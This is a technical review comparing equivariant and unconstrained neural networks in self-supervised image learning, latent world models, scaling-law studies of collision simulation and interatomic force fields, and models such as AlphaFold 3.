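### Why the nearest comparison isn't clean

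Equivariant self-supervision, from *Equivariant Contrastive Learning* (Dangovski, Jing and colleagues, 2021), is the baseline closest to SymReg. It starts with contrastive learning, which pulls the embeddings of related inputs together and pushes others apart, and adds a small network that has to identify the transformation that produced an input.

This method doesn't specify how the transformation acts on the embedding. If the four compass points are coded as 0, 5, 1 and 7, a small network can learn to read the direction from the code, even though no affine map of the codes reproduces a quarter turn. Comparing the method with SymReg therefore seems to isolate the effect of a simple action.

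However, the methods also differ in other ways. In the control tests, the contrastive term pulls each state's embedding towards that of the next state, which may remove the fast changes that a controller needs. With this term alone, the frozen encoder scored only 100 ± 17 on Inverted Pendulum, and adding the prediction of the agent's move raised the score to 456 ± 190. SymReg has no contrastive term, so some of its advantage may come from not suppressing these changes. The contrastive method also trains on the identity of each move, while SymReg needs to know only which transitions share a move. The two methods use different losses to prevent collapse.

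A cleaner test would compare an encoder trained with the barrier alone to one trained with the barrier and the distance loss, but the published table doesn't include this comparison. The closest pair is the frozen autoencoder and frozen SymReg with a decoder, since a decoder pushes both encoders to keep different images apart. On Inverted Pendulum, the autoencoder scored 30 ± 15 and SymReg scored 600 ± 200, a gap of about 2.8 standard errors. On Reacher and Swimmer, their scores were nearly equal. The results therefore support the claim that the action matters on only one of the three tasks. Even on Inverted Pendulum, the benefit could come from learning about motion in general, because SymReg learned from transitions and the autoencoder from reconstructing images.

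### Four ways to treat the action in image recognition

Larger tests use self-supervised image recognition. Researchers train an encoder without labels, then train a linear classifier on its frozen embeddings. Four methods differ in how much of the group action on the embeddings they specify.

Dangovski and colleagues specify the least about how transformations should act on embeddings. Their method, E-SSL, trains a network to identify which of four quarter turns produced an image. Gupta and colleagues' method, CARE, requires each alteration of the images, such as a crop or a colour change, to act on all embeddings as the same rotation or reflection, but does not specify which one.

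Garrido, Najman and LeCun (2023), in *Self-Supervised Learning of Split Invariant Equivariant Representations*, divide the embedding into two halves. One half should stay the same when the object rotates, and the other should be multiplied by a matrix that a second network computes from the known rotation.

*DUET* (Suau, Danieli and colleagues, 2023) specifies the most about how an embedding should represent a transformation. It arranges the embedding as a table with eight columns, whose totals encode, for example, the angle of a rotation. An explicit formula gives the column totals that each angle should produce.

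| Method | Baseline and task | Baseline | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| E-SSL | SimCLR, CIFAR-10 | 92.0% | 94.1% |
| E-SSL | SimCLR, ImageNet, 800 passes | 71.9% | 72.5% |
| CARE | SimCLR, four image datasets | lower | higher on all four |
| Split embedding | VICReg, classifying 3D objects | 84.7% | 82.9% |
| Split embedding | VICReg, predicting rotation (R²) | 0.41 | 0.73 |
| DUET | SimCLR with quarter turns, CIFAR-10 | 81.5% | 83.5% |

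SimCLR is a standard contrastive method. Like SimCLR, VICReg pulls related embeddings together, but it prevents collapse by keeping their coordinates varied and uncorrelated. R² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always predicting the average.

#### Gains without a specified action

E-SSL shows that sensitivity to a transformation can help even if nobody specifies how the transformation acts on the embedding. On CIFAR-10, Dangovski and colleagues trained the network either to ignore or to identify each of several transformations. Ignoring horizontal flips and loss of colour improved the features, while identifying the transformation worked better for quarter turns, vertical flips, shuffled image tiles, blurring and inverted colours. Blurring isn't a group action, since no blur undoes another, so the benefit doesn't depend on group structure.

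Training SimCLR to ignore quarter turns cut its accuracy from 92.0% to 86.3%, while training it to identify them raised accuracy to 94.1%. Making half of the embedding ignore the turns and the other half identify them gave 91.3%. The gain from identification depended on details unrelated to symmetry, as E-SSL reached only 92.7% without the usual random alterations to the rotated images.

Dangovski and colleagues prove that an encoder can be non-trivially equivariant if two transformed images share an embedding only when they come from the same original and the same transformation. This condition makes the encoder injective on the transformed images, so the proof guarantees that some action on the embedding exists but does not specify its form.

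Researchers disagree about whether identifying the transformation makes an embedding equivariant. Suau and colleagues write that it does, while Garrido and colleagues object that it doesn't guarantee a mapping between the embeddings. An example supports the objection. Suppose two objects share an embedding when upright but have different embeddings after a quarter turn. A classifier can still predict every orientation correctly, but no action can send the shared upright embedding to both of the turned ones.

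#### Preserving angles

CARE is closest to SymReg because it uses the inner-product loss. Gupta and colleagues report that CARE is more accurate than SimCLR on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, STL10 and a 100-class subset of ImageNet, averaged over five runs of the linear classifier. They also found that adding the loss to MoCo-v2, another contrastive method, improved accuracy on the ImageNet subset.

An ablation on CIFAR-10 removed parts of the loss. Training only to spread the embeddings out gave features about as good as those of an untrained network. Adding the angle loss made the features useful, but still worse than those from ordinary contrastive learning. The best results also needed the invariance term, which pulls altered copies of an image together. Encouraging a simple group action on the embeddings therefore improved a method that already worked, but couldn't replace the invariance term.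 The best weights for the angle loss were small, between 0.001 and 0.01.

Gupta and colleagues tested whether each alteration of the images acted as a rotation of the embeddings. For each of 20 random alterations, they found the single rotation that best mapped the embeddings of the original test images to those of the altered ones. The remaining error was lower for CARE than for SimCLR for almost every alteration. An embedding that ignored the alterations would also pass this test, since the identity would fit perfectly, so they also divided the angle error by how far the embeddings moved. CARE was again better.

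#### Splitting the embedding

Garrido and colleagues built a dataset of about 2.5 million images of 52,472 three-dimensional objects to test both object recognition and sensitivity to rotation. They found that earlier methods with a learned action often became invariant. Those methods fed the embedding and the rotation into one linear layer, which could set the weights on the rotation to zero. Their predictor computes its whole matrix from the rotation, with no constant term, so it can't ignore the rotation in this way.

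Replacing the predictor in EquiMod, an earlier method, raised its rotation score from 0.47 to 0.60 without changing its classification accuracy of 87.2%. Splitting the embedding as well raised the score to 0.73, close to the 0.76 of a network trained on the true rotations, but the split method classified objects less accurately than its own baseline.

SimCLR with an added network that predicts the rotation did better on both measures without any specified action, reaching 85.1% on classification and 0.75 on rotation. Garrido and colleagues point out that this method trains on the same task as the rotation test. The test also uses a three-layer network to predict the rotation, and such a network can decode a complicated action as well as a simple one.

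The split embedding has a clearer advantage on tasks that use the group action itself. Garrido and colleagues applied the learned matrix to the embedding of one view of an object and looked for the nearest embedding among the object's 50 views. On validation objects, this found the correct view 30% of the time, compared with 5% for EquiMod with the same type of predictor and 2% by chance. The method that only predicts the rotation provides no matrix, so it can't do this task.

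Even so, the learned matrices need not form a group action, because no loss term makes the matrix for a combined rotation equal the product of the separate matrices. The signs of the matrices are also a problem. Garrido and colleagues describe rotations by quaternions, lists of four numbers in which q and −q stand for the same rotation, but a linear formula without a constant term gives q and −q opposite matrices. The matrices can therefore at best multiply as the quaternions do, and they can't form an action of the rotations themselves.

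#### Writing down the action

DUET's embeddings can also be edited directly. A decoder turned the edited embeddings into rotated or recoloured images, with reconstruction error up to 66% lower than with SimCLR's embeddings and up to 70% lower than with E-SSL's.

As printed, the formula replaces the column totals with those for angle g, whatever the current angle is. Applying a quarter turn twice would then give a quarter turn instead of a half turn. To satisfy the rules of a group action, the program has to read the current angle from the columns and add g, which DUET's embeddings allow.

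Whether DUET improves classification depends on the baseline. On CIFAR-10 with the full set of image augmentations, DUET reached 83.5%, compared with 81.5% for a SimCLR network that learns to ignore quarter turns. But SimCLR trained without quarter turns reached 87.4%, and E-SSL reached 89.3%. On CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, DUET with quarter turns also scored below both E-SSL and SimCLR without turns.

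DUET did better with colour changes, reaching 63.3% on CIFAR-100 with hue as the transformation, against 61.3% for SimCLR and 58.9% for E-SSL. Suau and colleagues also tested the eight-column table without the action loss, which fixes its column totals. Averaged over all five colour changes on CIFAR-100, accuracy was 62.4% without this loss and 62.5% with it. But in tests with only cropping and quarter turns, the loss raised accuracy from 38.3% to 47.3%, above E-SSL's 44.4%. The weight on the loss was 1,000 in the cropping test and 10 with the full set of alterations. Suau and colleagues did little tuning, so a better weight might narrow the gap with E-SSL in the full setting.

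Across these methods, specifying the action more fully doesn't reliably improve classification. It helps more when the later task requires transforming an embedding, as in finding a particular view or generating a rotated image. Classification is a poor test of the claim about simple actions, because the label usually stays the same when the image is transformed.

### Latent world models with exact equivariance

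A predictor of future states has to move embeddings at every step, so it should benefit more from a simple group action. *Understanding the Role of Equivariance in Self-supervised Learning* (2024) reports that equivariant architectures can help models trained with equivariance losses to fit the data and to generalise. Wang goes further and makes both the encoder and the predictor exactly equivariant. The embedding is a set of two- or three-dimensional vectors, and rotating the scene rotates all of them together.

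To check whether this symmetry survives training, Wang compared the prediction for a rotated state with the rotated prediction. The largest difference after training was about 0.000004 in two dimensions and 0.00002 in three, compared with about 5 for ordinary networks. The symmetry survives because each weight multiplies a whole vector, so the layer is equivariant whatever the values of the weights. Three different optimisers gave similar results. A full weight matrix that was equivariant only at the start drifted away from equivariance during training on noisy data. A companion paper, *Conformal Orbit-Valid Trust Horizons for Equivariant World Models* (2026), uses a similar check and reports relative errors at the limit of machine precision for grid rotations in two dimensions and of about 0.0001 for a learned three-dimensional encoder.

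Wang also tested the approach on recordings of a real robot arm, with 1,240 transitions from 40 episodes. An ordinary network with 4.5 times as many weights did about as well as the equivariant one on the recorded orientations (relative errors of 0.004 and 0.003). On randomly rotated copies, the ordinary network's error was 11.4 times as high, while the equivariant network's error didn't change. Wang produced these copies by rotating the recorded positions and commands on a computer, so they don't show how a real arm would behave if mounted sideways.

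#### How the baselines affect the result

Wang trained ordinary and equivariant networks on the same data with the same procedure, and the ordinary networks had 4.5 to 7.4 times as many weights. But in the main comparison the ordinary networks were not trained on rotated examples, and augmentation closed most of their gap with the equivariant networks on new orientations.

The largest ratios in the study come from a test that also moves the objects. In that test, the ordinary network's error rose by a median factor of 24.8, and by a factor of 157 in the worst run. Wang attributes the worst figure to translation, because the ordinary network received raw coordinates while the equivariant encoder first subtracted the object's centre. Any network can subtract the centre. In a test with several objects, an ordinary network that processed each object separately, with that object's centre subtracted,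 had the same error after the objects moved to new places. Its error still rose 16.7-fold when the objects turned to new orientations, so the equivariant encoder's advantage on rotations remains.

#### What exact equivariance costs

In one of Wang's tests, each object exerted a twisting force on the others, so the network had to multiply vectors together. Errors were scaled so that predicting no change would give an error of 1. On familiar orientations, the ordinary network's error was 0.07 and the equivariant network's was 0.30. On new orientations, the ordinary network's error rose about 12-fold, to roughly 0.8, while the equivariant network's stayed at 0.30.

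The equivariant network fell behind on familiar orientations because its simple layers can't form products of vectors. Adding a layer that computes cross products closed a median of 25% of the gap. Giving the predictor the full list of points instead of an embedding solved the task. Wang concludes that much of the remaining error comes from the encoder, which loses information when it pools the points into a fixed-size embedding. An encoder can thus have a simple, exact action and still lose information the predictor needs.

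The same symmetry carries over to control if the planner is equivariant too. In 48 simulated tasks of pushing a block to a target angle, the equivariant model's final error was the same after Wang rotated the whole task. The ordinary model's error rose by 3.7 degrees on average, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 6.0. With an ordinary planner, the equivariant model's error changed from task to task, but not in a consistent direction. In a separate test with augmentation, the ordinary model's error on new orientations was 1.07 times its error on familiar ones, compared with 1.00 times for the equivariant model.

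All these comparisons are between an equivariant architecture and an unrestricted one. Wang's study therefore shows what a known, distance-preserving action guarantees, but doesn't compare that action with a more complicated one.

### Newer ways to learn an action

Recent world models use weaker or different constraints on the action. *World Models as Group Actions* (2026) adds a loss that encourages video-prediction models to follow the rules of a group action. Standing still should leave the predicted embedding unchanged, a movement followed by its reverse should restore it, and splitting a movement into parts in different ways should give the same result. Existing datasets lack such pairs of movements, so the method constructs them from recorded ones. The loss can correct a predictor that breaks these rules, but it doesn't require the action to be simple, because the "decode, transform,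 encode" action of any injective map already obeys them.

*Geometric Priors for Generalizable World Models via Vector Symbolic Architecture* (2026) uses a more restrictive design. The embedding is a list of complex numbers with absolute value 1, and each move multiplies each of them by a fixed complex number, which rotates it by a fixed angle. This action is linear and preserves distances, and a program can combine or undo moves by multiplication. It suits moves whose order doesn't matter, such as steps on an open grid.

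But multiplication gives the same result in either order, so this design can't represent moves whose order matters. Turning a triangle and then flipping it can give a different result from flipping it first, but an exactly equivariant embedding must give both results the same code. The problem is worse for rotations in three dimensions, because every such rotation can be written as g, then h, then the inverse of g, then the inverse of h, for some rotations g and h. The four multiplications cancel in the embedding, so an exactly equivariant embedding of this form must be invariant to rotation.

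In *Sensorimotor World Models*, the requirement that the agent's move be recoverable from the embeddings is the only protection against collapse, and the embedding collapses when the data contains no moves. In the experiments, the embedding kept what the agent could control and averaged out what it couldn't. The arm in Reacher can't control the target, so a controller relying on such an embedding might need another source of information about where to reach.

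## Scaling studies of equivariant and unconstrained models

An equivariant network that halves the error in a small experiment may keep, extend or lose that lead when trained with a million times more computation. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts a model's loss from its size, the amount of training data or the training computation. It is usually a power law, L = F/C^γ, where L is the loss, C is the number of arithmetic operations, and F and γ depend on the architecture and the task.

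On logarithmic axes this law is a straight line whose slope is set by γ. If two architectures have the same γ, the ratio between their losses is the same at every budget. Otherwise, the one with the larger γ eventually reaches a lower loss, and the ratio keeps growing. Richard Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) argues that general methods that exploit more computation tend to overtake methods with built-in human knowledge. Others reply that symmetries are facts about the physical world, so building them in should keep helping. In *Six Open Questions in Machine-Learned Interatomic Potential Foundation Models*, Creed, Rein and colleagues (2026) list this disagreement among the unsettled questions in predicting forces between atoms.

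### Colliding objects

Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2025), in *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, trained two transformers to predict how solid objects move and collide. Each simulated scene contains 3 to 10 objects, whose surfaces consist of about 5,500 triangles in total. The network receives the triangles at two successive moments and predicts where every corner will be at the third. The laws of motion stay the same when the scene is rotated, translated or reflected, provided that the direction of gravity changes with it, so the relevant group is E(3), which contains all these transformations.

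One network was a plain transformer. The other was the Geometric Algebra Transformer, which is E(3)-equivariant and stores much of its embedding in blocks of 16 numbers that can represent points, directions, rotations and translations. The researchers otherwise kept the two as similar as possible. Both let every triangle attend to every other, do not depend on the order of the triangles, and move each object as a rigid body.

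The budgets ranged from 10^16 to 10^19 operations, and at each budget the researchers tried several ways of dividing the operations between a larger model and longer training. The fitted laws for the best loss at a given budget were:

- plain transformer: L = 1.03/C^0.268
- equivariant transformer: L = 0.14/C^0.236

The 95% intervals for the exponents, 0.213 to 0.284 and 0.212 to 0.267, overlap almost completely, so the experiment gives no evidence that the exponents differ. The equivariant network's loss was about half the plain network's at every budget. On the fitted lines, the ratio of plain to equivariant loss falls slightly, from 2.3 at the smallest budget to 1.8 at the largest.

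Because the exponents are small, halving the loss takes far more than twice the computation. On these fits, the plain transformer needs about 21 times as many operations to match the equivariant one at the smallest budget, and about 9 times as many at the largest. If the central estimates were exact, the lines would cross near 10^27 operations, a hundred million times the largest budget in the study. That estimate is unreliable because the intervals are wide enough for the lines to converge, stay parallel or diverge.

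The equivariant transformer's saving in operations may not shorten training. Brehmer and colleagues calculated operations with a formula that gives 6 per weight and token (here, a triangle) for the plain transformer and about 61 for the equivariant one, which uses each weight many times. Two runs with the same calculated count could differ tenfold in training time, and the equivariant code in particular used graphics processors (GPUs) inefficiently. A tenfold slowdown would cancel most of the advantage. The fitted scaling law also underestimates the loss of the largest equivariant models, so their real lead may be smaller than it predicts.

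A second experiment fixed the budget at 10^18 operations and varied the amount of distinct training data from 2 million tokens (roughly 370 examples) to 200 billion. With the smallest dataset, training passed over each example about 600,000 times, and the plain transformer did much worse than the equivariant one. Augmentation with random horizontal shifts and rotations about the vertical closed the gap. With the largest dataset, training used each example only once. Augmentation made no difference, since a rotated copy of a new example is just another new example, and the equivariant network kept its lead.

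Augmentation can therefore replace built-in symmetry when data are scarce and training is long, but not when data are plentiful and training is limited by computation.

### Forces between atoms

In *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2026) found different slopes on another problem, predicting a molecule's energy and the force on each atom. Computing these quantities otherwise requires slow quantum-mechanical calculations. They used 34 million electrically neutral molecules from the public Open Molecules 2025 (OMol25) dataset, and in the main experiments they trained each network on each molecule at most once.

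All four architectures use message passing, in which each atom repeatedly gathers information from nearby atoms, but they compute different geometric features. The table gives the exponent γ for arithmetic operations and for hours on identical GPUs.

| Architecture | Geometric features | Largest model (weights) | γ, operations | γ, GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | Raw relative positions | 79 million | 0.142 | 0.21 |
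| EGNN | Invariant numbers and arrows | 63 million | 0.173 | 0.27 |
| GemNet-OC | Invariant distances and angles among up to four atoms | 8 million | 0.255 | 0.33 |
| eSEN | Irreducible blocks up to order 4 | 4 million | 0.403 | 0.45 |

With ten times the computation, the unconstrained network's loss falls by a factor of 1.4 and eSEN's by a factor of 2.5. The unconstrained network's fitted loss is 1.3 times eSEN's at 10^15 operations and 4.4 times eSEN's at 10^17. eSEN's advantage also appears in measured training time, unlike the advantage in the collision study.

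Under the fitted scaling laws, however, GemNet-OC has a lower loss than eSEN up to about 1.2 × 10^16 operations, and eSEN has a lower loss beyond that. A comparison at one small budget would have ranked the architectures differently.

Ngo and Ravanbakhsh also compared eSEN versions with irreducible blocks up to order 2 and up to order 4. The exponent rose from 0.35 to 0.40. Both versions are equivariant by design, so the difference comes from the group action on the hidden features. The effect is modest because the order-2 version has the smaller constant, and the two fitted lines meet only at several hundred times 10^15 operations, near the largest budget for this architecture.

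Two further tests showed that the gap didn't depend on the neutral molecules or on training for a single pass. On a more varied sample of 4 million structures, including metal complexes and fragments of biological molecules, the exponents were 0.10 for the unconstrained network and 0.30 for eSEN. In the second test, the networks trained for 100 passes over 1% of the neutral molecules. Without augmentation, the unconstrained network overfitted and its loss stopped following a power law. With augmentation, its exponent was 0.14, the same as for a single pass over fresh data, while eSEN's was 0.38.

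### Adding the symmetry through the loss

The same study tested whether a symmetry loss could give the unconstrained network the steeper slope. For each molecule, the program made five randomly rotated copies, rotated the correct forces to match, and added the average error on the copies to the ordinary loss with equal weight. The exponent for computation barely changed, rising from 0.142 to 0.147. Training took six times as many operations per molecule, and for the same amount of computation, the symmetry term gave a higher loss.

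The constant in the fitted law rose from 0.93 to 1.18. If the five copies had not helped the network, the sixfold increase in compute would have raised it to 0.93 × 6^0.142, or about 1.20. The copies therefore gave almost no benefit per molecule. This agrees with the collision study, where augmentation didn't help a network trained on each example once.

The exponent for data improved from 0.31 to 0.40, while the exponent for the number of weights fell from 0.28 to 0.25. In Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's formula, the smaller exponent means that the loss falls more slowly as the model grows, although they interpret it as a sign that extra weights reduce the loss more effectively.

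Their symmetry loss is augmentation at the output, comparing predictions with transformed labels without constraining the embeddings. Siamak Ravanbakhsh, the senior author, also co-authored the 2022 work that proposed SymReg, which regularises how the group acts on the embedding. The 2026 experiment shows that one kind of output loss, with one weight and one number of copies, wastes computation when fresh data are available, but it doesn't test regularising the embedding. The researchers also tried a loss based on infinitesimal rotations but couldn't train it stably.

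Averaging a trained network's predictions over rotated copies of the molecule gave a small improvement that levelled off at about 32 rotations. It left the exponent for the number of weights at 0.28 and lowered the constant by less than 1%. Elesedy and Zaidi's identity relates this gain to the equivariance error only for squared error, and this study used a different loss. Even so, such a small gain suggests that the unconstrained network had nearly learned the symmetry and that most of its remaining error lies in its symmetric part. If so, eSEN's lead comes mainly from what its layers can compute, since averaging recovers very little of it.

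### Does equivariance change the slope or the constant?

The two studies seem to contradict each other. In the collision study, equivariance lowered the constant and left the slope roughly unchanged, but in the molecular study the slope was nearly three times as steep for eSEN as for the unconstrained network. Both groups also fitted a more detailed law, L = A/N^α + B/D^β, where N is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. When a computation budget is divided optimally between N and D, the exponent for computation is γ = αβ/(α + β). The table shows where the disagreement arises.

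| Task and architecture | α (weights) | β (training tokens) | γ (computation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions, plain transformer | 0.909 | 0.379 | 0.268 |
| Collisions, equivariant transformer | 0.348 | 0.734 | 0.236 |
| Molecules, unconstrained | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.142 |
| Molecules, EGNN | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.173 |
| Molecules, GemNet-OC | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.255 |
| Molecules, eSEN | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.403 |

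In both studies, the exponent β for training tokens is higher for the equivariant model. It roughly doubles from the plain transformer to the equivariant one, and more than doubles from the unconstrained message-passing network to eSEN. The results for the number of weights differ, because the equivariant network gains much less from extra weights than the plain one on collisions, while eSEN gains much more than the unconstrained network on molecules. If the equivariant transformer had kept the plain transformer's α of 0.909, its γ would have been about 0.41, almost the same as eSEN's.

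The task may explain why it didn't. Brehmer and colleagues suggest that their equivariant transformer can represent free flight under gravity with very few weights, which gives it a good early score. To reduce the loss further, it must detect collisions precisely, which takes many ordinary features, as it does in the plain transformer. Modelling molecules does not divide in this way into an easy part and a hard part where geometric features help little.

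The models also differ in size and shape. The plain transformer in the collision study grew in depth and width together. In the molecular study, the unconstrained network performed worse when made deeper, so the researchers kept it at five layers and increased only its width, up to 79 million weights. EGNN and eSEN had twelve layers. The exponent of 0.142 was therefore measured on a wide, shallow message-passing network, and a better unconstrained design could have a steeper slope. eSEN's models ranged from 0.4 to 3.7 million weights, a narrow range for estimating an exponent.

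The four molecular architectures also differ in much more than symmetry. GemNet-OC uses atoms up to 10 ångströms away, while the others stop at 6. It has the second-best slope although it uses only invariant features, which rotations leave unchanged, and it beats EGNN, whose features include vectors. Its advantage may come from messages that combine the positions of four atoms, which have little to do with how the group acts on the embedding. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh describe the exponent as rising with the degree of equivariance, but the ranking fits equally well with the amount of geometry that each layer computes. Only the comparison between the two versions of eSEN separates these explanations, and there the exponent changed by 0.05.

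Given the theory, a large effect of symmetry on the slope is surprising. A molecule with 30 atoms has 90 coordinates and the rotation group has dimension 3, so Petrache and Trivedi's bound would change the exponent only from 1/90 to 1/87, a rise of about 3%. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh make the same point about dimensions and conclude that symmetry may do more than reduce the dimension of the data. The confounds are a simpler explanation. Another possibility, which neither study tests, is that equivariant layers exploit the recurring small groups of atoms that Lawrence and colleagues described, which a dimension count based on rotating the whole molecule leaves out.

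*EquiSELD* (2026), a small study from a different field, trained networks to identify sounds and locate their sources, using 100 to 400 minutes of recordings. The equivariant network outperformed an attention-based network trained with rotations and reflections, and its lead was again largest with the most data. A fourfold range of data is too narrow to show whether the equivariant network scales better or its lead grew only temporarily.

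### Plain transformers on the same molecules

The unconstrained networks in the molecular study were all message-passing networks, because the loss of the plain transformers, with 10 and 38 million weights, soon stopped falling. *Transformers Discover Molecular Structure Without Physical Priors* (Kreiman, Bai and colleagues, 2025) reports success with a plain transformer on OMol25, which suggests that the earlier failure came from the training method. Kreiman, Bai and colleagues first trained the network to predict rounded values of the positions, energies and forces as if they were words in a text, and then trained it on the exact values. They also used batches of more than 1,000 molecules, while Ngo and Ravanbakhsh used 64 for most of their networks.

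Their largest transformer had a billion weights and used 8.5 × 10^19 operations, about the same number of operations as a small eSEN with 6 million weights trained on the same 4 million molecules. The table compares the two on molecules with compositions absent from the training set. Errors are in thousandths of an electronvolt (meV), or meV per ångström for forces.

| | eSEN, 6 million weights | Transformer, 1 billion weights |
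|---|---|---|
| Energy error | 129.8 | 118.0 |
| Force error | 13.0 | 18.4 |
| Time for a system of 100 atoms (milliseconds) | 26.3 | 17.2 |

The transformer's energy error was 9% lower and its force error 41% higher. It also ran faster, despite having over 150 times as many weights, because GPUs and their software suit its dense matrix operations.

This result shows that the scaling exponent of one unconstrained architecture is a poor guide to the others. Extrapolating the laws fitted on the 4 million varied structures to the transformer's budget predicts a loss about 13 times higher for the unconstrained network than for eSEN. In fact, the transformer's force error was only 1.4 times eSEN's, and its energy error was lower. Loss and error are different quantities, and the extrapolation goes hundreds of times beyond the fitted range, but a 13-fold gap should still have been visible.

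In the first stage of training, the transformer's errors also followed power laws, up to a billion weights. In the second stage, laws fitted to models with 5 to 90 million weights correctly predicted the performance of one with 306 million. But Kreiman and colleagues compared the transformer with an equivariant network at only one budget. That isn't enough to tell whether the two models scale with the same slope, so the dispute remains open for transformers on molecules.

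*A recipe for scalable attention-based MLIPs* (Qu, Wood and colleagues, 2026) tested built-in geometry at a larger scale. It used AllScAIP, an attention-based network whose architecture does not enforce rotational equivariance. Two optional encodings give the network the directions and distances between atoms. The table shows its errors with both encodings and with neither, with energy errors in meV per atom.

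| Weights | Training molecules | Force error, with / without | Energy error, with / without |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | 4 million | 9.35 / 10.21 | 1.46 / 1.75 |
| 85 million | 4 million | 6.88 / 7.55 | 1.16 / 1.25 |
| 35 million | 102 million | 6.61 / 7.22 | 0.85 / 0.98 |
| 85 million | 102 million | 5.10 / 5.23 | 0.67 / 0.64 |

In the network with 85 million weights, the extra data shrank the encodings' benefit on forces from about 10% to 3% and reversed their benefit on energy. In the smaller network, the benefit on forces stayed at about 9%. More data therefore wasn't enough to make the encodings unnecessary, because the network also had to be large enough to learn the geometry itself. Removing the encodings made the larger network 3.6 times faster, so a network without them could be made larger and still run as fast as one with them.

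Neither version has equivariant layers, so the experiment concerns only geometric inputs. It supports the bitter lesson for hand-made features, but it doesn't measure how equivariant layers would compare at 102 million molecules.

An unconstrained network may need more passes over the data without needing more computation to train. In *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials*, Bigi, Pegolo and colleagues (2026) trained PET, a message-passing network without built-in rotational symmetry, on SPICE, a dataset of drug-like molecules and protein fragments. With 190 million weights, PET had a lower error than eSEN on 12 of 14 measures. PET made three times as many passes over the data, but each pass took less computation, and the researchers estimate from running speeds that both networks used about the same amount in total. This comparison, too, was made at only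 one compute budget.

### Which symmetries scale can teach

The networks called unconstrained all have some symmetry. The plain transformer in the collision study does not use the order of its tokens, and the unconstrained message-passing network uses relative positions, so shifting a molecule does not change its output. When Ngo and Ravanbakhsh removed the symmetry under shifts, the loss rose. The dispute is therefore mostly about rotational symmetry.

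Bigi and colleagues explain this choice with a rough estimate of how many transformed copies a network would need to see. They assume that the energy changes noticeably when an atom moves by about 0.1 ångströms and that the relevant atoms lie within about 4 ångströms.

| Symmetry | Copies needed |
|---|---|
| Mirror inversion | 2 |
| Rotations | about 20,000 |
| Shifts within a repeating cell 10 ångströms wide | about 1,000,000 |
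| Reorderings of 30 neighbouring atoms | 30!, or about 3 × 10^32 |

The count for rotations comes from dividing the surface of a sphere with a radius of 4 ångströms into squares 0.1 ångströms wide. A large dataset can supply that many, especially since similar groups of atoms occur in many orientations. The other counts underestimate how well networks can generalise. Kreiman and colleagues gave their transformer an artificial ordering of the atoms, and after training the predicted energy changed by less than 5 meV on average when they shuffled the order, even though the network had seen only a tiny fraction of the 30! orderings.

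Their transformer also learned rotations well. The average cosine similarity between its predicted forces for a rotated molecule and its predicted forces for the original, rotated the same way, was above 0.99, where 1 means the directions agree exactly. The training data included random rotations, and without them scale may not help. Wang's world models were trained on only some orientations. The ordinary networks' equivariance error stayed between about 0.34 and 0.73 even with 313 times as many weights and 16 times as much data, while the equivariant networks' error was below 0.000001.

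### Regularising the embedding in larger models

*Learning Inter-Atomic Potentials without Explicit Equivariance* (Elhag, Raja and colleagues, 2025) introduces TransIP, a method closer to SymReg than an output loss is. TransIP trains an ordinary transformer f together with a small network T that takes a rotation g and an embedding as input. The added loss is the squared distance between f(gx) and T(g, f(x)), so T learns how rotations act on the embedding. The losses on energies and forces discourage the embedding from collapsing to a single point.

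On OMol25, TransIP had a lower force error than the same transformer trained with random rotations. Both models had 14 million weights and made five passes over the data. With 1 million molecules, the force error was 255 meV per ångström for TransIP and 600 for the model trained with rotations. With 4 million, the force errors were 147 and 180, and the energy errors were nearly equal. The benefit of regularising the embedding therefore shrank as the data grew, as did the benefit of built-in geometry in AllScAIP.

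As the models grew, the pattern reversed. TransIP's force error fell from 147 to 74 with 85 million weights and to 58 with 302 million, while the error with augmentation rose from 180 to 368 and then 485. A larger transformer shouldn't do so much worse on the same task, and the billion-weight transformer trained with rotations reached 18.4 on the same benchmark. The augmented baseline probably needed different training settings, so these gaps are weak evidence about the symmetry loss.

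After 80 passes, the largest TransIP model had a force error of 14.7, compared with 13.0 for the smallest eSEN and 6.8 for a medium-sized one. Elhag and colleagues didn't train the augmented transformer that long, so we don't know how much the embedding loss contributed to TransIP's result.

TransIP also leaves out the most important part of the 2022 proposal. SymReg requires the action on embeddings to preserve distances or angles. TransIP, like other methods that use a second network to predict the transformed embedding, allows any action that network can compute, however complicated.

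The researchers checked afterwards whether the learned action was simple. For a given rotation, they fitted one distance-preserving matrix to map the embeddings of 100 molecules to those of the rotated molecules, and this removed much of the difference between the two sets. The test is easy to pass with only 100 molecules and, as is usual for transformers of this size, several hundred dimensions. Fitting the matrix on some molecules and testing it on others would settle whether the action is simple. None of these scaling studies has held the architecture fixed and trained large networks at several budgets, with and without a penalty that makes the action on the embedding simple.

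## Evidence from deployed scientific models

Several prominent models that generate molecular structures have dropped built-in rotational symmetry, but most of the leading force fields, which predict the energy of a group of atoms and the force on each one, have kept it.

### Generating molecular structures

AlphaFold 2 and AlphaFold 3, from Google DeepMind, predict the three-dimensional structures of proteins. AlphaFold 2 builds equivariance to rotations and shifts into the part that predicts coordinates. AlphaFold 3 uses a transformer there and learns the symmetry through data augmentation. In *Equivariance is dead, long live equivariance*, the molecular modelling researcher chaitjo writes that the newer design is much simpler, scales more easily, and extends naturally to complexes of many kinds of biological molecule, modelled atom by atom.

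Wang and colleagues at Apple made a similar choice for conformer generation, the task of producing the three-dimensional shapes a given molecule can take. Their Molecular Conformer Fields, like AlphaFold 3, is a diffusion model built on a transformer. Diffusion models learn to remove noise from corrupted structures, and generate new structures by starting from pure noise and removing it step by step.

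Diffusion models may tolerate broken symmetry better than force fields do. A force field that gives two orientations of one molecule different energies must be wrong about at least one of them, whereas a diffusion model can turn two rotated copies of the same noise into different structures that are both valid. The partly denoised intermediate structures also have no physical meaning, so chaitjo expects built-in physics to help diffusion models less. The number of passes over the training data matters more, and a transformer can make more passes on the same hardware.

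Erik Bekkers of the University of Amsterdam disputed this, citing experiments in which equivariant diffusion networks scaled better than unconstrained ones with the same number of weights. chaitjo replied that it would be more practical to compare networks by operations or training time. The choice matters because equivariant layers tend to use each weight many times, as they did in the study of colliding objects.

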